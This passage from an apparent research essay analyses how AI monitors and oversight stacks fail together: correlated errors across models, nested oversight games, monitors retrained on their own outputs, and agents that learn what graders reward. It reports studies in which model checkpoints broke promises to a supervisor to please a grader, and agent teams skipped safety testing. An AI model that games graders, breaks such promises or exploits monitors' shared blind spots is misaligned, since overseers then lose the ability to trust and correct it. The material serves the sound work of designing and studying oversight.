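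The same limits apply to Anthropic's test of human approval, in which testers missed 86.4% of the planted commands and the classifier missed 11%. If a person like these testers also checked everything the classifier let through, the two together would miss 9.5% of the planted commands, assuming their errors were independent. The figure could be anywhere from 0% to 11%, depending on how much their errors overlap. It can't be calculated from the published block rates, but Anthropic could work it out from its records, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

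### How often different models make the same mistakes

Two large studies from 2025 measured the overlap between models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the study corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

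If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version of κ also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this.

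Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after they controlled for it. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). If this carries over to monitoring, a monitor will be most lenient towards the agents that resemble it. They note that their evidence is correlational, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its capability.

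The second study, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, asked how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used two public leaderboards and a set of job applications:

| Data | Models | Items per model | Same wrong answer | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
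| Ratings of job applicants | 20 | 1,800 | – | – |

The ratings have no single wrong answer, so for them the study correlated the models' deviations from human ratings, and again found strong agreement. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Two Helm models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

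For oversight, how often two monitors are wrong together is a more useful figure than these percentages, which don't translate directly into a miss rate. A monitor that calls an action safe or dangerous can be wrong about that action in only one way, so two monitors that both err on it always give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also found that a judge using its own answers as the key overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks shared mistakes as correct. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answers are mistaken. A monitor weaker than its agent might therefore flag good work and miss the mistakes they share.

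### What a panel of models adds

Several studies from 2026 measured whole panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average error correlation φ, they carry as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. The first five already provided 1.96, and even an endless supply of similar judges would never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

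That 5.1% happens to match the example with the 5-point blind spot, but the individual judges were wrong about a third of the time, far more often than the monitors in the example. Kohli also treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, on items chosen to include many that people disagree about, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent judges. When all nine judges agreed on an item, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

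*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation, 0.21, among ten judges, which together were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different providers.

Knowing the correlation between every pair of monitors isn't enough to work out how often they all fail at once. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10 of 100 dangerous actions, and any two of them have two misses in common. If those are the same two actions for every pair, 2% of the dangerous actions get past the whole stack, but if they are a different two for each pair, none do. The correlations are 0.11 in both cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and shows how much it can matter. Of 330 maths problems, 17 (5.2%) were solved by none of the 67 models,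 which came from 21 providers. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With a count of only 17, the 95% interval for the true share is 3.0% to 8.1%.

Chen also points out that voting, like any rule for picking one model's answer, fails when every model is wrong. Accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, and most voting rules fall short of that limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

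A company can block an action whenever any monitor objects, so it misses only what every monitor misses. This gives monitors an advantage over models answering a legal question, where one right answer among fifteen is little use if nobody knows which it is. Blocking on any objection also produces more false alarms. If four monitors each wrongly flag 0.4% of 100,000 harmless actions a day, and their false alarms don't overlap, 1,600 flags reach a team that can handle 600. If the monitors wrongly flagged some of the same actions, the team would have fewer to review.

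### Choosing different models, and finding shared errors without an answer key

An obvious remedy is to take the monitor from a different model family than the agent. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervisors built like the agents they supervise can fail with them, so adding levels of supervision isn't enough unless the supervisors are diverse. The paper offers no data. Gorbett and colleagues tested the remedy on pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families. The models judged whether fixed claims were true, and the tests mostly used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its written answer.

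Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn much more from testing the pair it plans to use than from knowing the models' families. Using probes instead of written answers lowered the average share from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as those in the written answers.

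Using a different kind of checker may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", a cheaper and faster type of judge. The study could not establish whether the judges' training caused this overlap or whether the human labels followed unstated conventions, which would make both kinds of judge look wrong on the same cases.

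Measuring shared errors normally requires cases with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this. They present each claim together with its opposite, such as "this number is smaller than that one" and "this number is larger than that one". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error, because the statements can't both be true. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the test could show without labels that at least 11% were. A company could apply the same test to its monitors by asking them whether a command stays within the user's request and, separately, whether it goes beyond it.

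The test finds only contradictions. If both monitors accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish their answers from a correct verdict. This makes the test weakest for consistent monitors, which are the ones a company would prefer.

### A bound for several overseers

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a bound that holds even if all the overseers err in the same direction. An agent proposes several actions, including a safe baseline such as doing nothing. Each overseer i gives every action a a score qi(a), and the penalty for an action is the sum of its differences from the baseline a0:

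Δ(a) = |q1(a) − q1(a0)| + … + |qN(a) − qN(a0)|

The system then picks the action that maximizes usefulness − λΔ, where λ sets how cautious the system is. If overseer i's scores are never off by more than σi, the penalty is off by at most 2(σ1 + … + σN). The factor of 2 arises because one error can push the action's score up while another pushes the baseline's score down.

The bound is useful only if perfect overseers would give every harmful action a penalty larger than the bound. Suppose ten overseers score actions from 0 to 1, and perfect overseers would each score a harmful action 0.3 away from the baseline, for a total penalty of 3. If each score is off by at most 0.1, the penalty can be off by up to 2, so it is at least 1. If an unconstrained agent would gain at most 1 in usefulness from the harmful action, then λ = 1 is enough to stop it, compared with 1/3 for perfect overseers. If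 scores can be off by 0.2, the penalty can be off by up to 4, which is more than 3, so the bound no longer guarantees any penalty.

Each overseer has to separate harmful actions from the baseline by more than twice its largest error. Adding overseers of the same quality doesn't relax this condition, because doubling their number doubles both the ideal penalty and the possible error. A shared blind spot violates the condition, since an overseer that detects no difference between a harmful action and the baseline has an error as large as that difference. The bound is therefore most useful for overseers that judge every action imprecisely but don't miss any harmful action entirely.

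In practice, Overman and Bayati don't rely on knowing the errors. After each action they adjust λ by

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is the harm observed, α the harm rate they are willing to accept and η the step size. They tested this on 300 coding tasks. In about half of them, the agent had instructions to plant a vulnerability in its most thorough solution, and ten weaker models reviewed its proposals. With α set at 5%, the system chose a vulnerable solution in 5.0% of tasks, against 55% without oversight. It also solved only 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% when it always took the baseline. The adjustment held harm to the target, but the reviewers told good solutions from bad ones too poorly to save much of the useful work.

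The number of overseers mattered little, because λ adjusts to whatever penalties it gets. In a second test with other models, the harm rate at the same target was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten.

The adjustment depends on someone noticing the harm. The researchers knew which solutions contained vulnerabilities, but a company often wouldn't. If the people who report incidents miss the same harms as the overseers, ℓ stays at zero, λ falls after every action, and the system gets less cautious as it does harm. Overman and Bayati add that a method for controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

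### Nested oversight

The stacks above have several checkers for one agent. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the checker of a still stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each step as a game between checker and checked model, with skill measured in Elo points, the rating system from chess. If their ratings in the game are G and H, the checker wins with probability

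1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a player who is 400 points ahead wins ten games out of eleven. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the steps' chances.

Here is an invented example. At equal general ability, the checker is 400 points ahead in the game, and every extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. A company wants to oversee a model that is 800 points stronger than the one it trusts:

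| Steps | Gap in ability at each step | Chance for each step | Chance for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9% |

Adding steps makes each one more likely to succeed, but the chance of success at any step never exceeds ten in eleven. Four steps is best here, because beyond that the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit. If the checked model has the advantage at equal ability, Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best.

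They fitted such curves to four games between language models. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, they estimate these success rates:

| Game | Task of the checker | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find hidden functions in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

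Debate looks much safer than it is because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while someone playing at random would almost never win the other games.

The models played only single steps, so the figures for several steps rest on the assumption that the steps are independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. If successes tended to occur together, all four steps in the example could succeed up to 76% of the time instead of 33%. This dependence would help nested oversight because it needs every step to succeed, whereas a stack of monitors needs only one monitor to object. But a model could also inherit a flaw that its checker overlooked and then be a worse checker itself, which would make later steps less likely to succeed.

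Nested oversight, as modelled here, is a chain because no error returns from the stronger models to the weaker ones. It therefore passes the small-gain test at any success rate, including 9.4%.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Layers can also fail together because of how a company divides the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

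Teams of agents mostly chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two other models. In a second task, where a news recommender had to trade off views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing a model on its own, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave on another task.

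Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 4 points after accounting for these three behaviours, which would explain 84% of it. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

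The 84% may be somewhat too high. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased it toward finding neglect in the bad runs. However, it had to support each label with a quotation.

Several natural remedies were unreliable:

- Reviews of each coder's work did not reliably close the gap, whether separate reviewers, the other coders or the manager carried them out.
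- Telling those reviewers to focus on the safety of the whole system didn't change that.
- A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not on the recommender.

Teams did best when the manager first wrote down the safety requirements and one coder was in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it. This brought them close to single agents in nearly every case. The written requirements alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found problems, though they seem to have made each agent's own part more cautious. In a further test on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect. All the models were Anthropic's, so other models may respond differently.

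*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a related problem among agents that work for different people. The study compared a single coordinator with teams that had one agent per user, in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

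In a clinic setting where facts about urgent patients arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some patients in time. In 80% of those cases, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was often not the problem. Messages between agents didn't reliably help, and Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without them (81% against 70%). Explicit instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

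These agents had competing users and weren't checking one another, so the results bear on oversight only indirectly. But both studies found agents that could have acted and didn't, much as Gaube and colleagues expected of two overseers in hiring. The same could easily happen in the coding pipeline, where the reviewers are responsible for flagged cases and whoever wrote the policy rule is responsible for the threshold, but nobody is responsible for dangerous actions that the monitor never flags. A company could make one person responsible for those actions, with the authority to sample unflagged actions and change any layer. That person's blind spots would then affect every layer, so someone else should choose the cases for the outside checks. One lead may also not be enough for a large system. In the shared-budget setting, a lead improved teams of every size, but the best-led teams beat the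 coordinator only with four or eight users, not with sixteen.

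## Monitors and rules revised from their own results

The gains a company has measured in its pipeline can change when it retrains the monitor on the past month's flags and verdicts, rewards the agents for work that passed, or rewrites the policy rule to fit the incident log. The four-layer pipeline meets the small-gain condition only while the monitor's gain from the agents is below about 0.83, so a retraining that raises this gain from 0.5 to 0.9 would remove the guarantee. The earlier theorems don't cover such changes because they assume that every layer keeps responding in the same way.

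### Retraining on data that the model has influenced

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they are later retrained on. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a customer will default, the bank charges more interest, which makes a default more likely. The bank then retrains the model on defaults it helped cause.

A monitor can influence its own data in the same way. Suppose it flags actions that are much riskier than normal, and each month the company sets the normal level θ to the average risk score in last month's log. Agents take more risks under a more tolerant monitor, so a higher θ raises the next average. If that average is 0.04 + 0.8θ, then

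θ(t+1) = 0.04 + 0.8θ(t)

which settles at 0.20.

In general, θ stands for all the parameters of a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once the model is in use. Retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the cases that the previous model produced. Whether this settles depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by a distance d, the distribution shifts by at most εd. This shift is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
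- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. The slope, taken with respect to the parameters, changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or in the case.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature. The slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining two models leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single model that further retraining doesn't change.

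To see why, suppose two models are a distance d apart, and retraining turns the first into G and the second into G′. The average loss on the second model's data has its minimum at G′, so its slope there is zero (leaving aside any limits on the parameters). Switching to the first model's data moves the cases by at most εd on average, so the slope at G′ changes by at most βεd. The average loss on the first model's data has its minimum at G, and its slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance from G. G′ is therefore at most βεd/γ away from G.

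The monitor's normal level is an average, which minimizes squared error. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so only ε matters. The table starts from a level of 0.30 and compares two strengths of response. For ε = 1.2, the average is −0.04 + 1.2θ, so retraining would again leave a level of 0.20 unchanged.

| Month | Normal level, ε = 0.8 | Normal level, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
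| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

If the agents keep responding like this at ε = 1.2, the normal level reaches the top of the scale in month 12, and the monitor flags nothing.

This is the small-gain condition for a loop of two parts. The data respond to the model with a gain of at most ε, and retraining responds to the data with a gain of at most β/γ. The loop also amplifies in the same way: the agents' average would be 0.04 under a monitor with a normal level of zero, but the loop raises it to 0.04/(1 − 0.8) = 0.20. Perdomo and colleagues show that whenever εβ/γ is 1 or more, retraining never converges in some cases. So, as with the small-gain condition, one can't improve the limit without knowing more than ε, β and γ.

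### Premises that fail for language models

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and Perdomo and colleagues show that non-convexity can keep retraining from converging even if the data barely respond to the model. In their example the loss is βyθ, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, and the data sit at y = εθ. Retraining always picks an extreme value, so θ jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that if any one of the three assumptions fails, repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge. However, *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that it does converge for some non-convex losses under a slightly different assumption about how the data respond.

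The limit on sensitivity is a bigger problem for oversight, because monitors act on thresholds. Suppose a monitor predicts the chance that a command does harm and blocks it if the prediction is at least ½. While the command is blocked, the log records no harm, so retraining lowers the prediction to 0. The monitor then allows the command, harm follows, and the next retraining raises the prediction to 1. Perdomo and colleagues use the same numbers in an example with no stable point, where the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. This cycle occurs even if the log has no delay. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps in the data are common when decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a threshold. A company can avoid this particular cycle if reviewers judge what a blocked command would have done, instead of counting its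 harm as zero.

The theorem also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same distribution of data both times. This assumption fails when agents learn or when engineers remember last month's rule.

Real logs are finite. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on finite data gets within a distance δ of the stable point if εβ/γ is below ½ and the number of cases grows like 1/(εδ)^m, where m is the number of features that describe a case. With ten features, halving δ takes about a thousand times as much data, and a language model's input has far more than ten features.

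### Settling in the wrong place

Even when retraining converges, the result may be a bad model, because each round ignores how the new model will change the data. Let θ be the effort a company puts into explaining the monitor's blocks to its engineers, and z the benefit per unit of effort, which depends on how much the engineers trust the explanations. If effort costs ½θ², the net loss is ½θ² − zθ. Each quarter the company chooses the effort that minimizes this loss given current trust, which is θ = z. If trust then adjusts to effort so that z = 0.8θ, effort falls by a fifth every quarter and approaches zero.

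The loss is 0 at zero effort, but it would be ½θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ² if the company held its effort at any other constant level θ. The company's quarterly revisions have therefore led it to the worst choice available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which this happens whenever εβ/γ lies between ½ and 1, a range in which the theorem guarantees convergence. The damage is limited when the response is weak (small ε), since the stable model and the best one are never more than 2Lε/γ apart, as Perdomo and colleagues prove. Here L is the most that the loss changes per unit of change in a case.

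These results assume that the labels in the data are correct, but in the coding pipeline the labels come from reviewers, who may be wrong. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a model that generates its own training data, has a verifier reject the implausible examples, and retrains on the rest. A monitor that labels actions itself and then trains on the labels that reviewers accept would work in much the same way.

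Their theory uses linear regression, in which the true parameters are θ* and the verifier believes them to be θc. The verifier accepts an example if it is close enough to what θc predicts. Yi and colleagues prove that for a suitable way of retraining, the model θk after k rounds satisfies

E|θk − θc|² ≤ ρ^(2k) E|θ0 − θc|² + noise

where E denotes an average over the randomness in the data, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted examples grows without limit. The inequality looks like an ISS bound, but it measures the distance to the verifier's belief, and the truth θ* doesn't appear in it. The model ends up at θc because the filter rejects more examples on the side away from θc. A stricter verifier gets it there sooner but doesn't change where it ends.

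This can look like success for a while. Suppose the right flagging threshold is 0.62, the reviewers believe it is 0.70, and the monitor starts at 0.50. With ρ = 0.8 and no noise, the threshold goes to 0.54, 0.57, 0.60 and 0.62 in the first four rounds, and the error falls from 0.12 to almost nothing. A company that tested the monitor at that point would conclude that the method works, but the threshold then keeps rising towards 0.70, where the error is 0.08.

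Yi and colleagues ran three experiments:

- In a simulated regression with a biased verifier, the model converged to the verifier's belief over 60 rounds.
- An image generator started from 500 real images of handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that the verifier rated most realistic. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or got worse, and without any verifier it fell severely.
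- A small language model wrote news summaries and retrained for 15 rounds on the eighth of them that best matched reference summaries. Its scores rose and then levelled off, while without filtering they hardly changed.

The last experiment is closest to a language-model monitor, but its verifier had the reference answers, so it couldn't show a model drifting towards a verifier's mistakes. The evidence for that drift comes from the regression and, less directly, from the images. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that for language there may be no single true model to converge to. In the pipeline, the verifier may drift too, because reviewers who treat the monitor's past decisions as precedent move their own beliefs towards the monitor's, and then neither gives the other a fixed reference.

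### Agents that learn what the grader rewards

Training can also change the agents' responses. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

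Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish the two cases by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other set it is the reverse. The models were checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

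| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also tested conflicts between the grader and users, leadership or EU law on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader more at later checkpoints of the four tested, while its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

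Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training models to please a known authority and testing whether it could identify that authority. It mostly could, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model. Whatever the reason, a small gap in the grader's favour at a single checkpoint is weak evidence, and growth in the gap over training is stronger. These checkpoints never had the safety training that a released model gets, so the percentages don't describe the agents that companies use.

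The experiment didn't measure ε, but it suggests how ε could grow. If agents trained on a company's own monitor change in the same way, their behaviour follows the monitor's settings more closely after each round. A pipeline could start with εβ/γ at 0.8 and drift past 1 even if the company doesn't change how it retrains the pipeline. Training against a monitor can also make the monitor less informative, because agents may learn to pass it while keeping the behaviour it is meant to detect.

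### Two sound rules and a bad schedule

Frequent revisions can destabilize a pipeline even if every version of the policy rule is stable. Suppose a monitor has a list of exceptions, reviewers have a handbook, and staff delete half of the errors in both each week. Under rule A, the company updates the list from the handbook, and each wrong handbook entry adds two wrong exceptions. Under rule B, it updates the handbook from the list, and each wrong exception adds two wrong handbook entries.

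Rule A: x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 2y(t), y(t+1) = 0.5y(t)

Rule B: x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 2x(t)

The two documents form a chain under either rule, so each rule passes the small-gain test. If each document starts with ten errors, the number of wrong exceptions in the list under rule A goes to 25, then 22.5, 16 and 11, and eventually to zero. If the company alternates between the rules every week, it creates a loop that neither rule contains, and it has 56 wrong exceptions and 236 wrong entries after four weeks.

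The remedy is a minimum time between rule changes, which control theorists call a dwell time. The table shows by how much the errors grow or shrink, in the long run, over one full cycle of both rules:

| Weeks under each rule | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.14 |

The company must keep each rule for at least five weeks, even when the other rule looks better. After a week of rule A, the list is long, and rule B would shorten it. After a week of rule B, the handbook is the problem, and rule A looks better. Eslami and Yu (2026) argue in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* that an AI agent can likewise destabilize a system by always choosing the controller that seems best at the moment.

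A gap between two thresholds, known as hysteresis, enforces a minimum time between changes, called a dwell time. Suppose a company tightens its rule when the miss rate reaches 10% and relaxes it only when the rate falls to 5%. If the rate can't change by more than one point a week, at least five weeks pass between changes.

### A budget for adaptation, delay and switching

Eslami and Yu study an AI agent that runs a control system, such as a vehicle's, and may adjust its own controller, switch to another one, or wait for slow tools. Engineers have long had stability conditions for each of these on its own. Eslami and Yu combine them into one condition, which they call a stability budget. In slightly changed notation, its main terms are

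r > sρ + bτ + (ln ν)/T

Here r is the rate at which errors decay while nothing changes, and each term on the right reduces that rate. The agent adapts at a speed of at most ρ, and each unit of speed reduces the rate by s. The total delay is at most τ, and each unit of delay reduces the rate by b. Each switch can multiply the Lyapunov function by up to ν, and T is the average time between switches. The full version adds terms for agents that revise their goals or rearrange their workflow.

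Suppose that errors in a company's pipeline decay at a rate of 0.10 a week, that delay uses up 0.03 of this and retraining the monitor 0.02, and that a rule change can multiply the errors by 1.5. This leaves 0.05 for rule changes, so they must be at least ln 1.5/0.05, or about 8 weeks, apart. If the company retrains the monitor twice as fast, retraining uses up 0.04 and the minimum rises to 13.5 weeks. In many companies one team would retrain the monitor and another would revise the rule, and neither could tell from its own work whether the total was still within the budget of 0.10. Eslami and Yu conclude that separate decision-makers need a shared budget or a supervisor.

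The paper's simulations show the trade-off but don't really test the bound. In the stable case, the decay rate is 0.609 per second, and the terms for adaptation, delay and switching, which must total less than that rate, add up to 0.392. In the unstable case they add up to 5.27, more than eight times the decay rate, so neither case tests the region near the limit. With no adaptation or delay, the formula requires at least 1.30 seconds between switches to guarantee stability. The paper puts the simulated limit at about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another, and the higher figure would contradict the guarantee. The rate of 0.609 also leaves out the influence of the simulated system's delayed state. When that is included, the paper's matrices give a slowest decay rate of only about 0.1 per second at zero delay, which the total would exceed even in the stable case.

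Eslami and Yu say that the condition is cautious, covers only a single agent, and leaves out misunderstandings of language. They also say that the constants may be hard to verify for language models. This is the main obstacle to applying the condition to oversight, since nobody has measured s, b or ν for a monitor or a policy rule.

### An agent and an overseer that learn together

Layers that change at the same time don't have to work against each other. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let an agent and its overseer learn simultaneously. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks, and the overseer either trusts it or oversees. A correction happens only if the agent asks and the overseer oversees. The agent's underlying policy, which proposes the actions, stays frozen, so the only thing the agent learns is when to ask.

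Both players receive the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Any change that improves one player's result therefore improves the other's too, so they can't cycle as the two rules did. Overman and Bayati prove that if some pair of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, one of the safe pairs needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without allowing unsafe actions.

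They also bound what this costs in performance on the task. If each correction loses at most ε compared with the frozen policy, the total loss is at most

ε/(1 − γ)

Here γ is a discount factor, the weight of the next step relative to the current one, and ε is a loss per step. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10, the discounted total of losing 0.1 at every step. The bound covers useful work, not safety. If the overseer corrects the agent by shutting it down, the bound applies only if shutting down is nearly as good as carrying on.

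Learning is guaranteed to settle, but it can settle on a bad outcome. If the overseer always trusts the agent, the agent is better off not asking, because asking lowers its reward and changes nothing. If the agent never asks, overseeing is wasted effort. Neither player can do better by changing its behavior alone, however large the penalty for unsafe actions, so the two can remain without any oversight.

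They avoided it in the experiments. One experiment used a small grid world with lava that the frozen policy had never encountered. Both players began by intervening about half the time and ended with no violations, intervening in 28% of steps. In the other experiment, both players were 30-billion-parameter language models handling 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

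The "human" in this experiment was a language model, and the researchers had marked the risky steps and set the penalties in advance. A company that took its penalties from its reviewers' verdicts would train both players to agree with the reviewers. The game also relies on the agent asking when it should, because the overseer can't step in otherwise. A weaker guarantee holds when the two players' rewards differ slightly. If each reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a move towards autonomy that benefits the agent can lower the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ).

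### Slower updates and outside checks

Slower updates are the simplest remedy to try, but they only delay the drift and can't make this loop stable. Suppose the company moves the monitor's normal level only a share α of the way to the new average each month. With ε = 1.2, the distance from 0.20 then grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2α a month, which is above 1 for every positive α. At α = 0.1 the distance doubles in 35 months, compared with about four months for full updates. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that when εβ/γ is 1 or more, gradual retraining can fail to converge whatever step sizes are used.

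The result is different if the data respond in the opposite direction, as they would if agents took fewer risks under a tolerant monitor, perhaps because they no longer looked for workarounds. With a response of −1.2, full updates overshoot by more each month, but moving halfway multiplies the distance from the settling point by only −0.1, so the level settles almost at once. Slower updates therefore reduce overshooting and rapid switching, but they don't stabilize a loop that reinforces its own errors. They also don't change where a loop settles, so a monitor with a biased verifier still eventually reaches the same wrong threshold.

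*Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* proposes pauses for testing, which would remove the delay between an error and its correction. But one commenter replied that controllers "are only as good as the feedback you send them". If the tests rely on the same reviewers whose verdicts trained the monitor, a longer pause won't reveal their shared blind spots.

Outside checks can both stabilize the loop and change where it settles, provided the company acts on them. Suppose independent auditors study a fixed set of tasks and judge that the normal level should be 0.05, and the company gives their figure a weight w in each update. The auditors' figure doesn't depend on the monitor, so the factor ε falls to (1 − w)ε. For ε = 1.2, any weight above one sixth makes the loop stable. For ε = 0.8, the loop was already stable but settled at 0.20. A weight of one quarter lowers this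 to 0.11, and one half lowers it to 0.075.

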